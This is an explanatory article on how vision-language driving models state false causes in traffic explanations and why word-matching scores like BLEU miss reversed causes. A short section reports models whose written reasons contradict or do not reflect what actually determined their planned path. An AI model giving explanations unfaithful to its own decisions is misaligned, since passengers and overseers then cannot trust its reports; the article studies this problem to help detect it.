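# Wrong causes in vision-language models' explanations of traffic situations

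## How vision-language models explain traffic, and what a sound explanation requires

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text. Researchers usually call it a video-language model when the input is video. Given a few seconds of dashcam footage and a question such as "Why did the car stop?", the model answers in ordinary sentences. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, sort the questions that researchers put to such models about traffic into perception, planning, and spatial, temporal and causal reasoning. The answer to a causal question has to state what brought something about, not just list what is in view. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs a driving action or a planned path. The ego vehicle is the one that carries the camera and whose behaviour the model explains or plans.

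An explanation can get causes wrong even when everything it mentions is in the video. As an invented example, suppose it starts raining in a clip while the ego vehicle is moving at motorway speed, and a model outputs, "The weather changed because the vehicle was travelling fast." The weather did change and the vehicle was travelling fast, but the rain would have started even if the vehicle had been moving slowly. This is a causal error, a stated cause-and-effect link that is false of the scene even though the things it links may be present.

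A hallucination, by contrast, is content that the input does not support, such as a pedestrian who is not in the video. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly but draws a similar distinction within it. In "dynamic distortion", the model detects the right entities but misstates how events unfold, for instance by reversing cause and effect. In "content fabrication", the video contains no evidence for the claim. This distinction depends on what the frames show, so it fits the weather sentence imperfectly. No frame could show whether speed affects the weather, and we rule the link out because we know how weather works.

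### Origin of the task

Much of the work on explaining driving in words goes back to the BDD-X dataset. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built it from 6,984 dashcam videos of about 40 seconds each, or about 77 hours of human driving. They asked crowd workers who knew US driving rules to imagine themselves as driving instructors. The workers marked when each action began and ended, then filled in separate boxes for what the driver was doing (moving into the left lane, say) and why (the school bus in front is stopping). The dataset has over 26,000 annotated actions.

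The workers saw only the video, and nobody asked the drivers. The workers' reasons are therefore what a competent observer would take the cause to be, and the researchers call them "post-hoc rationalizations". The researchers also trained a small network to produce such pairs, and had three judges rate its output on 250 video intervals. For the best version, a majority of judges accepted 93.5% of the action descriptions but only 66.0% of the explanations. That network is long obsolete and its results are little guide to current models, but they show that the gap between describing an action and explaining it was there from the start.

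### Where driving systems use explanations

One purpose of these explanations is to reassure passengers. Yamazaki, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who work at Nissan, start from the observation in *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* that passengers grow anxious when they cannot tell what the vehicle has recognised and why it acts as it does. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* that leading commercial driving systems have begun to use video-language models for live narration. Their benchmark includes a model that its developers had fine-tuned to analyse crash videos, and users of such a model often want to know what caused the crash.

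Explanations also serve as training data. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) used VLMs such as GPT-5 to write reasons for driving clips on a large scale, then trained its own VLA on them. A false reason in a training label can mislead more people than one given to a single passenger, because the newly trained model may repeat the error across its own explanations.

Alpamayo also shows the use that bears most directly on safety, which is generating reasoning before a planned path. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes a prompt that puts the reasoning before the future trajectory. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) traces the field's move in this direction, from language as an extra training signal to a VLM placed directly in the loop of perception, reasoning and planning.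 The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns against treating language for training, for planning on the road and for explaining afterwards as the same, because each needs its own kind of verification.

### From frames to a "because"

Most video-language models share one pipeline, which Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write as

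$$z_{1:L} = P(E_v(x_{1:F}))$$

Here $x_{1:F}$ are the $F$ sampled frames, $E_v$ is a vision encoder, $P$ is a connector, and $z_{1:L}$ are the $L$ vectors that reach the language model.

The first step is to sample frames from the video. Manalu and colleagues take 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, and their clips average 7.7 seconds, so they sample about one frame every half second. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how well models locate events in time, also samples two frames per second. The video-language model Qwen2.5-VL also merges each pair of consecutive frames by default, so at that rate one group of vectors would represent about a second of traffic. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time.

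The encoder cuts each frame into small squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its contents. In *Alpamayo-R1*, an image of 448 by 280 pixels yields 32 by 20 squares, and halving the resolution in both directions leaves 160 vectors. The connector then converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which a small network compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into a single token, the unit a language model works with. A token can represent a word, part of a word or, in this case, a patch of image. In the same model, a written time, such as 3.0 seconds, precedes each group of frames.

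Wu and colleagues note that this compression can remove brief events, small objects and long-range relations, any of which may be the cause the model is asked about. The Nissan system is an extreme case because it works from a single camera image. In one scene, the vehicle ahead was slowing in congestion, but every version of the model reported it as either accelerating or stopped. Yamazaki and colleagues attribute this to the lack of information about time.

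After the connector, pictures get no special treatment. The image vectors in Qwen2.5-VL go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the context and repeats. The probability of a whole explanation $y$ of $N$ tokens, given the input $x$, is therefore a product of single steps:

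$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

In the rain clip, suppose the model has already produced "The weather changed because". The continuation has to fit both the frames and the words so far. "The vehicle" is a common phrase in text about driving, and "was travelling fast" fits well after it because the frames show speed. Text about driving also often mentions weather and speed together, though usually with rain as the reason people slow down. Each step can be reasonable given the one before, but no step checks whether speed can change the weather.

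Training does not add such a check either, at least in its basic form. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, set out the loss for the reasoning text of a current Alpamayo model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

In this formula $y$ is the reference explanation. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to each reference token, and a separate loss trains the path. The scene enters only as the input $x$. No term compares the stated cause with what happened on the road, and the word that states the cause has the same weight, $1/N$, as an article or a comma. If the references are true, imitating them well will often produce true causes, which is why the method works to the extent that it does. But if a reference gives "sunny weather" as the reason for a manoeuvre, the loss also falls when the model repeats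 it. *Alpamayo-R1* reports superficial causes of this kind in earlier driving datasets.

Some developers now go beyond imitation. After imitation training, NVIDIA's team applied reinforcement learning in which a large reasoning model grades the explanations and a further reward favours agreement between the reasoning and the action. This adds a judgement about causes to training, but that judgement comes from another model. The trained VLA still writes its explanation token by token, and nothing separately checks the result.

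### Three questions about one explanation

An explanation is sound if the things it names are present, the causes it states are true of the scene, and it reflects what determined the vehicle's action. The third condition is called faithfulness, and it is independent of the first two.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. A traffic light turns red in the rain, the car ahead stops for it, and an ego vehicle controlled by a VLA brakes. Suppose experiments on the VLA have shown that it braked for the car ahead and would have done so whatever the colour of the light.

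| Explanation | Things there? | Causes true of the traffic? | Reflects the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The car ahead stopped because the light turned red, so this vehicle is braking for that car." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with "A pedestrian is waiting at the kerb" added, when there is no pedestrian | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The car ahead stopped because it was raining, so this vehicle is braking for that car." | Yes | No | Yes |
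| "The car ahead stopped because the light turned red, so this vehicle is braking for the light." | Yes | Yes | No |

The last explanation also states a false cause for the ego vehicle's braking, but its error is about the network's planning rather than the traffic scene. In footage of human driving, such as BDD-X, the driver's reason for braking is part of the scene, and an observer can make a fair guess at it. When a network plans the path, the reason lies inside the network, so a driving instructor watching the clip would accept "braking for the light" even though it is false.

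Published systems show that a model's text can fail to match or explain its action. In one Nissan example, driving on at a steady speed was the right action, but one version of the model explained it by saying that the vehicle in front was stopped. The human annotation cited a safe distance to that vehicle. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that existing driving models state decisions that contradict the path they output. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns of a less visible problem, in which the text looks like reasoning but a separate planner produced the action.

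In Alpamayo, the network that generates the path can access the language model's internal state for the images and motion history as well as for the reasoning text, so in principle it can bypass the text. Kim, Son and colleagues found that when they removed parts of the model but kept those that mattered most for the text, the reasoning was preserved but the predicted path got worse. A readable explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model still drives well. Testing whether the text affects the path at all requires experiments that change one and observe the other.

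### Kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from comparing a model's explanation with a reference text. This can be done by counting shared words, as the BDD-X researchers did alongside their human ratings, or by using an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answer. Both methods measure agreement with whoever wrote the reference. A judge can allow for different wording, but its verdict may still be coarse. Manalu and colleagues' judge gives a single yes or no on whether an answer captures the same event in its cause, the road users responsible and the timing, so a "no" does not show which of these the answer got wrong.

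People who watch the video can check whether the things an explanation names are there, and they can usually tell whether a stated cause is credible because they know physics and traffic rules. They are less able to judge whether the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its output. The BDD-X study compared explanations tied to the image regions that the driving network attended to with explanations free of that constraint. Judges accepted 66.0% of explanations from the best constrained version and 64.0% of the unconstrained ones, a difference of five clips in 250.

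Controlled tests instead check whether a model used the video to reach the right answer. Wu and colleagues describe the usual controls, which are to withhold the video, show a single frame, or shuffle the frames. If accuracy barely changes, the answers did not depend on the sequence of events, and the model probably guessed any correct cause from the wording of the question or the look of the scene. Pairs of nearly identical videos with different correct answers serve the same purpose.

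The strongest evidence that an explanation is faithful comes from an intervention, which changes one factor while holding the rest fixed. In the red-light example, one would turn the light green, leave the car ahead in place, and see whether the VLA still brakes. Checking the text against the path is easier and can expose a contradiction. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since both may follow from the same image features without either depending on the other.

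Driving results are even less direct evidence about causes. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. This is good evidence that reasoning text can help a model drive, but an average gain over many clips cannot show whether the cause stated for any one clip was true.

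## The ways a stated cause can be wrong

We can judge the cause stated for a single clip by a widely used account of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X alone would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) describes theories of this kind as treating causes as handles for manipulating effects. Brake lights come on almost every time a car slows down, but they don't cause the slowing, because switching them on by hand would not slow the car.

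The same test works on a whole explanation once we draw it as a causal graph. Suppose a van wants to turn across the oncoming lane and stops to let a cyclist pass. The ego vehicle, which is going straight on, brakes behind it:

cyclist approaches → van stops → ego vehicle brakes

Each arrow is a separate claim, so one can be false while the other is true. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, writes such graphs as equations. Let $C$, $V$ and $E$ equal 1 if the cyclist approaches, the van stops and the ego vehicle brakes, and 0 otherwise. Then

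$$V = C, \qquad E = V$$

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right side determines the left but not the reverse. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Setting $V = 0$ keeps the van moving, so $E$ becomes 0 and the ego vehicle does not brake. Setting $E = 0$ does not change $V$, because the van stops whether or not the ego vehicle behind it brakes. The arrow therefore runs from the van to the ego vehicle.

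Halpern's definition makes something a cause relative to a model, so wrong equations in the model can give a wrong cause. Two people can accept the definition and still disagree about which model fits the traffic situation.

### Pearl's levels of causal question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a test of causal reasoning for driving models, applies these levels to a vehicle that drives through a green light. The questions below follow that example.

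| Level | Notation | Driving question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid x)$ | How likely is a vehicle to proceed when we see a green light? |
| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | What would the vehicle do if the light turned red? |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | The light was green and the vehicle proceeded. Would it have proceeded had the light been red? |

The symbol $do(x)$ means that someone sets X to $x$ rather than just observing it. In the last row, $x'$ and $y'$ are the values that actually occurred, and $y_x$ is the outcome that would have occurred if X had been $x$.

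Answering a question takes information from the question's own level or a higher one. Watching traffic cannot by itself show what an intervention would do, and experiments do not settle every counterfactual. In Pearl's example, nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same patients without the drug. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) makes the same point with the qualifier "in general". The qualifier is needed because observations are sometimes enough to work out the effect of an intervention if we already know the causal graph.

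A model can learn what generally makes drivers slow down and still give a false reason for why a driver slowed in a particular clip. Rain generally makes drivers slow down, for example, but the driver in the clip may have slowed for a junction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) separates claims about particular events from general ones such as "Drowsy driving causes crashes". "Why did the car stop?" concerns a particular event, and it is harder to answer than it looks because Pearl's counterfactual level is where "Why?" questions belong.

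Research on driving models often uses "counterfactual" more loosely. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, point out that earlier work mostly examines how the vehicle's action might change given what it currently observes, which is a question about an intervention. They prefer accident videos because these let them ask in retrospect whether the accident would have happened without its underlying cause. Chembu and colleagues make the same distinction between their questions and an earlier dataset that simulates different actions forward in time.

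### Active, dormant and distractor

Most of what a dashcam shows has no effect on the vehicle carrying it. Chembu and colleagues sort visible things by what they do to the ego vehicle, using the removal of a thing as the intervention. An arrow $e$ from a thing $X$ to the ego vehicle is active if

$$\text{active}(e) \iff m(t_0) \neq m_{-X}(t_0)$$

Here $m(t_0)$ is the ego vehicle's motion at time $t_0$, meaning its speed, acceleration and change of heading, and $m_{-X}(t_0)$ is what that motion would have been if $X$ had been absent for the previous two seconds. So $X$ is active if the vehicle would have been moving differently without it.

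A dormant arrow has no effect now but is one realistic step away from having one:

$$\text{dormant}(e) \iff \neg\,\text{active}(e) \;\land\; \exists x' \in R_\delta(X) \text{ such that } \text{active}(e \mid X \mapsto x')$$

The set $R_\delta(X)$ contains the states that $X$ could reach in a single step within $\delta = 0.5$ seconds. A distractor is a visible thing with neither kind of arrow:

$$\text{distractor}(X) \iff \forall e = (X, \text{ego}):\ \neg\,\text{active}(e) \land \neg\,\text{dormant}(e)$$

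In their example, an ego vehicle approaches a junction with a green light overhead, a pedestrian by the crossing and a car parked on the right. The light is active, since the vehicle proceeds because of it. The pedestrian is dormant, because stepping into the road would change what the vehicle has to do. The parked car is a distractor. Removing the light is a slightly odd test, as a vehicle might also drive through a junction with no lights. Turning the light red is a more natural intervention.

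Small changes to this scene would change the labels. The dormant category covers only things that can decide to move and show some intention of entering the vehicle's path. A pedestrian standing still and facing away is therefore a distractor, and so is a parked car whose door might open. But if the ego vehicle is driving off-centre in its lane to clear a parked truck, the truck is active even though nobody is turning the wheel. The labels also depend on the route, so a car to the left may be dormant while the ego vehicle goes straight on and active once it has to move left.

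Some active causes have stopped affecting the motion by the time the model gives its explanation. Chembu and colleagues call a cause "sustaining" if removing it at $t_0$ would still alter the motion, such as a lead vehicle that the ego vehicle is following, and "triggering" if only its earlier presence mattered, such as a green light the vehicle has just passed. The last frame may therefore not show the true cause of a manoeuvre.

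### Causal errors

An explanation can reverse cause and effect, as in "The van stopped because the vehicle behind it braked." Both events are in the clip, but the van would still have stopped if the ego vehicle behind it had driven on. Pearl's example of the same asymmetry is that mud does not cause rain. The ego vehicle is usually the one reacting, but not always. In *CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked causal links in 2,066 driving clips. They recorded 2,742 direct causes running from other things in the scene to the ego vehicle and 69 running from the ego vehicle to something else, such as a car that gives way to it.

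A different error is to take one effect of a common cause for the cause of another, as in "The car slowed down because its wipers were on." Rain explains both. Suppose, with invented figures, that it rains in 20% of clips. Drivers use their wipers in 95% of rainy clips and 5% of dry ones. They drive slowly in 70% of rainy clips and 10% of dry ones, whatever the wipers are doing. About 60% of the clips with wipers on then show slow driving, against 11% of the clips with wipers off. That looks like a large effect. To find out what switching the wipers on would do, we average over the weather, $z$, in its normal proportions:

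$$P(\text{slow} \mid do(\text{wipers on})) = \sum_z P(\text{slow} \mid \text{wipers on}, z)\,P(z) = 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.22$$

Switching the wipers off also gives 22%, so they have no effect on speed. This calculation, which Pearl gives in general form, requires knowing the common cause, which in traffic may be out of sight. Chembu and colleagues give the example of two vehicles that brake at the same moment for a hazard outside the frame, and they draw a two-headed arrow between the vehicles. A model whose input shows only the vehicles may output that one braked because of the other.

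In the junction scene above, "The vehicle is keeping its speed because of the parked car" treats an object that is merely present as a cause. Strong models also seem to make this mistake easily. Chembu and colleagues used the VLM Claude Opus 4.6 to draft their causal graphs, and human reviewers then corrected 46% of the 3,189 valid ones. About 90% of the corrections changed the causal status of something in the scene, most often by relabeling a supposed cause as a distractor. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts may have contributed to the errors.

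An explanation can also omit a real cause. "The cars collided because the road was wet" may name a real contributing cause but leave out that one driver changed lanes without enough room. In *From Detection to Understanding* (2026), a study of models that explain traffic incidents, a fine-tuned VLM attributed a collision to a white car stalling and omitted the cause given in the reference answer, an unsafe lane change by a black SUV. Comparing the two answers does not show whether the white car stalled at all. If it did not, the model's explanation also contains a factual error about the scene.

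Causes that consist of something not happening are especially easy to omit. A driver can cause a crash by failing to look, signal or give way, but no object in the frame corresponds to that failure. Philosophers disagree about whether an absence can strictly be a cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. In practice, absences are also hard to test. *CausalDriveBench* tests a possible cause by removing it, which is impossible when the cause is a signal the driver never gave.

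"The vehicle is slowing for the pedestrian" is false if the pedestrian is only waiting and the vehicle is slowing for a bend. The true statement is that the vehicle would stop if the pedestrian stepped out. Leaving out the "if" presents a possible cause as an actual one. Chembu and colleagues found that awareness of such conditions was the weakest part of every tested model's reasoning. An explanation can also name a real cause but omit a condition it depended on. Halpern describes a forest so wet that a fire needs both lightning and a dropped match, and a car's skid may likewise have needed both hard braking and ice. "The car skidded because it braked" would then be true of this skid but badly misleading as a guide to other roads.

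The remaining causal error is an impossible mechanism, such as "The light turned red because it was raining." Recognizing this error takes fairly detailed background knowledge. For example, "The light turned green because a car was waiting" is true at junctions where a sensor in the road detects waiting cars, even though it seems to reverse cause and effect.

Hallucination can also lead to a false cause. In a case from *UDVideoQA* (2026), a dataset of questions about urban traffic video, the model correctly predicted a collision but added a pedestrian who was not there and details of injuries. *UDVideoQA* attributes this to a generic script for traffic accidents that the model had learned from text.

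### Structural errors

A structural error is a fault in how the parts of an explanation fit together. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied a similar fault in text by comparing a language model's reconstructions of a thesaurus, philosophers' biographies and citation records with their sources. Under his definition, which applies reasonably well to traffic, each statement may be plausible or even correct on its own, but the relations between the statements, or the directions of those relations, do not match the source.

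Swapped roles are the clearest traffic example. If a lorry runs into the back of a taxi, "The taxi ran into the lorry" has the right vehicles and the right kind of event, but makes the wrong driver appear to be at fault. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) contains a subtler version, written to test whether VLMs used as graders would notice the error. In the correct account, a heavy truck lost traction on an icy hill and a small sedan locked its brakes in an emergency. The altered answer still includes the truck, the sedan and the ice, but attributes the sedan's state to its own aggressive acceleration.

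An explanation can also put events in the wrong order, as in "The ego vehicle braked and then the van stopped." *VERHallu* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats order and cause as separate relations between events, each with a direction, and adds a relation between a main event and the smaller events it contains. It calls a mistake about any of these relations an "event relation hallucination", even if every event involved is present in the clip. Its clips come from *Mr. Bean*. Separating order from cause is sensible, because the correct order does not establish a cause. An effect can also seem to come before its cause when the driver is anticipating. Schmalfuss and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that should slow for a pedestrian approaching a crossing. The vehicle brakes before the pedestrian crosses because the pedestrian is approaching.

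A model may attach a property to the wrong vehicle. In another example from *From Detection to Understanding*, a grey SUV caused a collision by turning into a black sedan. The model described a black SUV travelling steadily in its lane, combining the sedan's colour with the SUV's body type and omitting the crash. In a report on who caused an accident, a wrong colour alone could implicate the wrong driver.

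Some explanations leave out a step. In an example from Schmalfuss and colleagues, a stop sign makes a van stop, and the van makes the ego vehicle stop. "The ego vehicle stopped because of the stop sign" gives the correct first cause and final effect but omits the van. In their data, 28% of clips contain a causal chain with at least two links, and the longest chains have five. They chose the clips for their complexity, so ordinary driving probably has fewer such chains.

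Finally, the conclusion may contradict the reasons, even if every reason is true, as in "The light is green and the road ahead is clear, so the vehicle must stop." Much the same error appears in the Nissan model's explanation, which gave a stopped vehicle ahead as the reason for driving on at a steady speed.

Causal and structural errors overlap. Reversing an arrow is both, and so is swapping roles in a collision if the explanation goes on to say who caused it. Putting an event in the wrong place in the sequence usually produces a false cause too. An explanation that leaves out a step can still give a true cause, as when it says only that the stop sign led to the stop. Attaching a colour to the wrong car is a causal error only if the colour identifies which car was the cause. "The light turned red because it was raining" has no structural fault, but the cause is false. A checker would therefore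 miss some false causes if it looked only for structural faults, and some confused explanations if it tested only the truth of each link.

### The weather sentence

The explanation "The weather changed because the vehicle was travelling fast" is impossible, since a vehicle's speed cannot change the weather. It also reverses cause and effect, because rain leads to lower speeds, and it links the weather change to fast driving, although rain tends to go with slow driving.

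There are nevertheless ways in which speed affects the rain that a camera records. Let $W(p,t)$ be the weather at place $p$ and time $t$, let $v(t)$ be the vehicle's speed and $p(t)$ its position along the road, and let $K(t)$ be the weather at the camera. Then

$$v(t) = f\big(W(p(t),t),\ \text{traffic}\big), \qquad p(t) = p(0) + \int_0^t v(s)\,ds, \qquad K(t) = W(p(t),t)$$

Changing the vehicle's speed cannot alter the weather at any given place and time, because speed does not appear in $W$, but it can change $K(t)$ through $p(t)$. If a stationary shower begins two kilometres ahead, the vehicle reaches it in 72 seconds at 100 km/h and in 144 seconds at 50 km/h. A 100-second clip would therefore contain rain only at the higher speed. For the clip at that speed, the explanation "It started raining on the windscreen during the clip because the vehicle was travelling fast" would be true.

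Driving faster also makes the drops hit harder. A drop falling at 8 metres per second through still air hits a stationary car at that speed, but it hits a car travelling at 100 km/h at about 29 metres per second. More drops also hit the windscreen each second. A passenger might well say that the rain had got heavier because the car sped up, which is true of the rain hitting the windscreen but not of the weather.

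Anyone judging a sentence like "The rain stopped because the vehicle entered a tunnel" has to decide whether it is about the world or about what the camera shows. The same goes for a pedestrian who "disappears" when a bus passes but has kept walking behind it. Chembu and colleagues use one type of arrow both for a signal that governs a lead vehicle and for a parked vehicle that hides a pedestrian. The signal changes what the lead vehicle does, but the parked vehicle may change only what can be seen of the pedestrian, not where the pedestrian goes.

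*CausalDriveBench* has no label for the weather error itself, because its graphs treat weather as background information rather than as a node that arrows can point to. *CASCADE* comes a little closer, since its annotators could record wet or snowy surfaces and name road features as causes of an action.

### When several causes are true

The simple test of changing one factor breaks down when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose an ego vehicle faces both a red light, $R$, and a stationary car, $L$, and would brake in exactly the same way for either:

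$$E = \max(R, L)$$

Turning the light green would not change how the vehicle drives, because the car is still ahead, and neither would removing the car, because the light is still red. Taken literally, the test therefore counts neither as a cause, and the formula for "active" gives the same result. In practice, Chembu and colleagues allow for this. When they answer whether the vehicle would drive the same way if the light were green, they have to take account of a car ahead that also limits its speed.

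Halpern's account handles such cases by counting the other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given factor. If that number is $N$, the factor's degree of responsibility is $1/(N+1)$. In an election won 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Here only one thing has to change before the other becomes decisive, so the light and the car each have a degree of 1/2. On this account, both "because the light was red" and "because the car ahead had stopped" are true.

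A cause need not be necessary for its effect. Suppose a driver brakes hard for a ball that rolls into the road, a moment before she would have had to brake for a stop sign. The ball caused her to stop, although she would have stopped without it. Philosophers call this preemption. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts still fail on some cases of this general kind, so there is no agreed definition of a cause to use instead. For traffic explanations, it is still useful to test whether removing the stated cause changes what the vehicle does. If it does, that is strong evidence that the stated cause was a real one. If it doesn't, one has to check for another cause that would have had the same effect before calling the explanation false.

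Annotators' judgements do not remove the difficulty. Schmalfuss and colleagues had independent reviewers check every annotation, which took half an hour to two hours of expert work per 20-second clip, but they still describe their links as human attributions that no intervention has verified. Annotators marked the cause as unknown in 335 cases, and that is probably the right answer more often than a fluent model's explanations would suggest. They also had to distinguish "because-of" links, for the direct cause of an action, from "influenced-by" links, for something that affects a decision without necessarily causing a particular action. Schmalfuss and colleagues give a green light as an example of an influence, whereas Chembu and colleagues count it as active, reasoning that the vehicle proceeds because of it. "The vehicle proceeded because the light was green" could therefore match the reference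 in Chembu and colleagues' dataset but miss the direct cause in Schmalfuss and colleagues'.

Even when people agree on the causal graph, their choice of "the" cause depends partly on what they regard as normal. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) gives the example of someone who leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic. Leaving at 5:20 might also have prevented the delay, but people blame the traffic. The choice also depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. The van ahead may explain why a car stopped instead of driving on, while the bus in the next lane may explain why it stopped instead of changing lanes.

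A model may lose marks for giving a true cause that differs from the one in a video clip's reference text, which usually gives only one. Crash investigators allow for more than one. In a study of fatal crashes involving medium-sized trucks, the US road safety agency NHTSA set out to identify both the "critical reasons" for the critical events and the "causal factors" in the crashes.

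## Why scores based on matching words miss wrong causes

Many papers on driving explanations still use keyword scores, which rise with the number of words or phrases an answer shares with a reference. A false cause can therefore score well if the model uses the reference's wording, which is more dangerous than marking down a true cause.

### How the scores work

The simplest keyword score is keyword recall, the share of a chosen list of words that the answer contains. Suppose the reference is "the car slowed because the rain became heavy" and the keywords are "car", "slowed", "rain" and "heavy". A model that answers "the rain became heavy because the car slowed" gets four out of four, although it reverses cause and effect. Better keywords would not help, because the two sentences contain exactly the same words, so any score that ignores word order has to give the reversed answer full marks.

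BLEU, which dates from 2002 and was designed for machine translation, takes some account of order by also counting runs of words:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $BP$ is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference, where $c$ is the answer's length and $r$ is the reference's. This version is called BLEU-4 because it counts sequences of up to four words.

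In the reversed answer, all 8 words match. So do 6 of the 7 pairs (only "heavy because" fails), 3 of the 6 triples and 1 of the 5 quadruples. The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty:

$$\left(1 \times \tfrac{6}{7} \times \tfrac{3}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.54$$

The correct paraphrase "it slowed down since rain was getting heavier" shares two words with the reference but no two consecutive words, so its BLEU score is 0. Some software avoids zeros by adding a small amount to empty counts (smoothing), but the paraphrase would still score far below the reversed answer.

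| Answer | Cause correct? | Keyword recall | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the rain became heavy because the car slowed" | No | 4/4 | 0.54 |
| "the car slowed although the rain became heavy" | No | 4/4 | 0.50 |
| "it slowed down since rain was getting heavier" | Yes | 2/4 | 0 |

Longer explanations make the problem worse. Suppose a single word such as "because" joins clauses of $a$ and $b$ words, each at least three words long. Swapping the clauses leaves every run inside them intact, so only runs that include the joining word can fail to match. That gives $p_1 = 1$ and, for $n$ from 2 to 4,

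$$p_n \geq 1 - \frac{n}{a+b+2-n}$$

With two clauses of 12 words each, an answer that swaps cause and effect scores at least 0.90.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. For the reversed answer, that sequence is "the rain became heavy", which is half the sentence. METEOR matches single words, including stems and synonyms, and makes a deduction when the matches are scattered. The deduction is small, so the reversed answer still scores about 0.97 by METEOR's original 2005 formula.

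Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, introduced a score for image descriptions that measures agreement with the consensus of several human descriptions. It compares runs of one to four words and gives less weight to runs that are common across the dataset. In the formula as *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives it, the weight of a run includes the factor

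$$\log\frac{\text{number of images}}{\text{number of images whose references contain the run}}$$

If the references for every image contain "because", this factor is $\log 1 = 0$, so the word that states the causal link adds nothing to the score. Longer word sequences such as "because the rain" still count.

*BERTScore* (2019) replaces exact matches with embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes for each token in its context. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), which applies the score to text about air quality, writes its precision as

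$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between token $i$ of the answer, which has $m$ tokens, and token $j$ of the reference. Recall does the same from the reference's side, and F1 combines the two. This is a real improvement for paraphrases, since "heavier" can now match "heavy" and "since" can match "because". The vectors also depend on the surrounding words, so a reversal changes them a little. But the formula still pairs each token with its closest counterpart anywhere in the other text, and "rain" and "slowed" have close counterparts in the reversed answer. Nothing in it compares which event is the cause. One wrong word in a long answer is also just one term in an average.

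### Agreement with human ratings

The case for keyword scores depends on how well they track human judgement. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this at the driving company Wayve, using 500 questions about short driving clips, with two reference answers per question. People rated the answers given by 15 models and two groups of humans. The researchers compared the average rating for each model or group with its average automatic score. A Pearson coefficient of 1 means the two averages fall on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and a Spearman coefficient of 1 means they rank the models and groups in the same order.

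| Score | Pearson | Spearman | Seconds to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingo-Judge | 0.993 | 0.950 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.988 | 0.941 | 812.4 |
| METEOR | 0.891 | 0.876 | 8.0 |
| BLEU | 0.881 | 0.835 | 0.1 |
| CIDEr | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.2 |

Lingo-Judge is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on answers people had marked right or wrong. It takes the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is correct. When there are two reference answers, the higher probability counts.

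BLEU's coefficient of 0.88 depends heavily on a few extreme cases. The two human groups have BLEU scores of 81 and 62 out of 100, while no model gets above 15.5. Without the human groups, the published scores give BLEU a Pearson coefficient of about 0.78. If we also leave out the weakest model, which had no fine-tuning on driving questions, it drops to about 0.53. For the same 14 models, Lingo-Judge stays at about 0.96. BLEU scores can separate people from models, and fine-tuned models from one that was not, but they are a poor guide to which of two similar models explains better.

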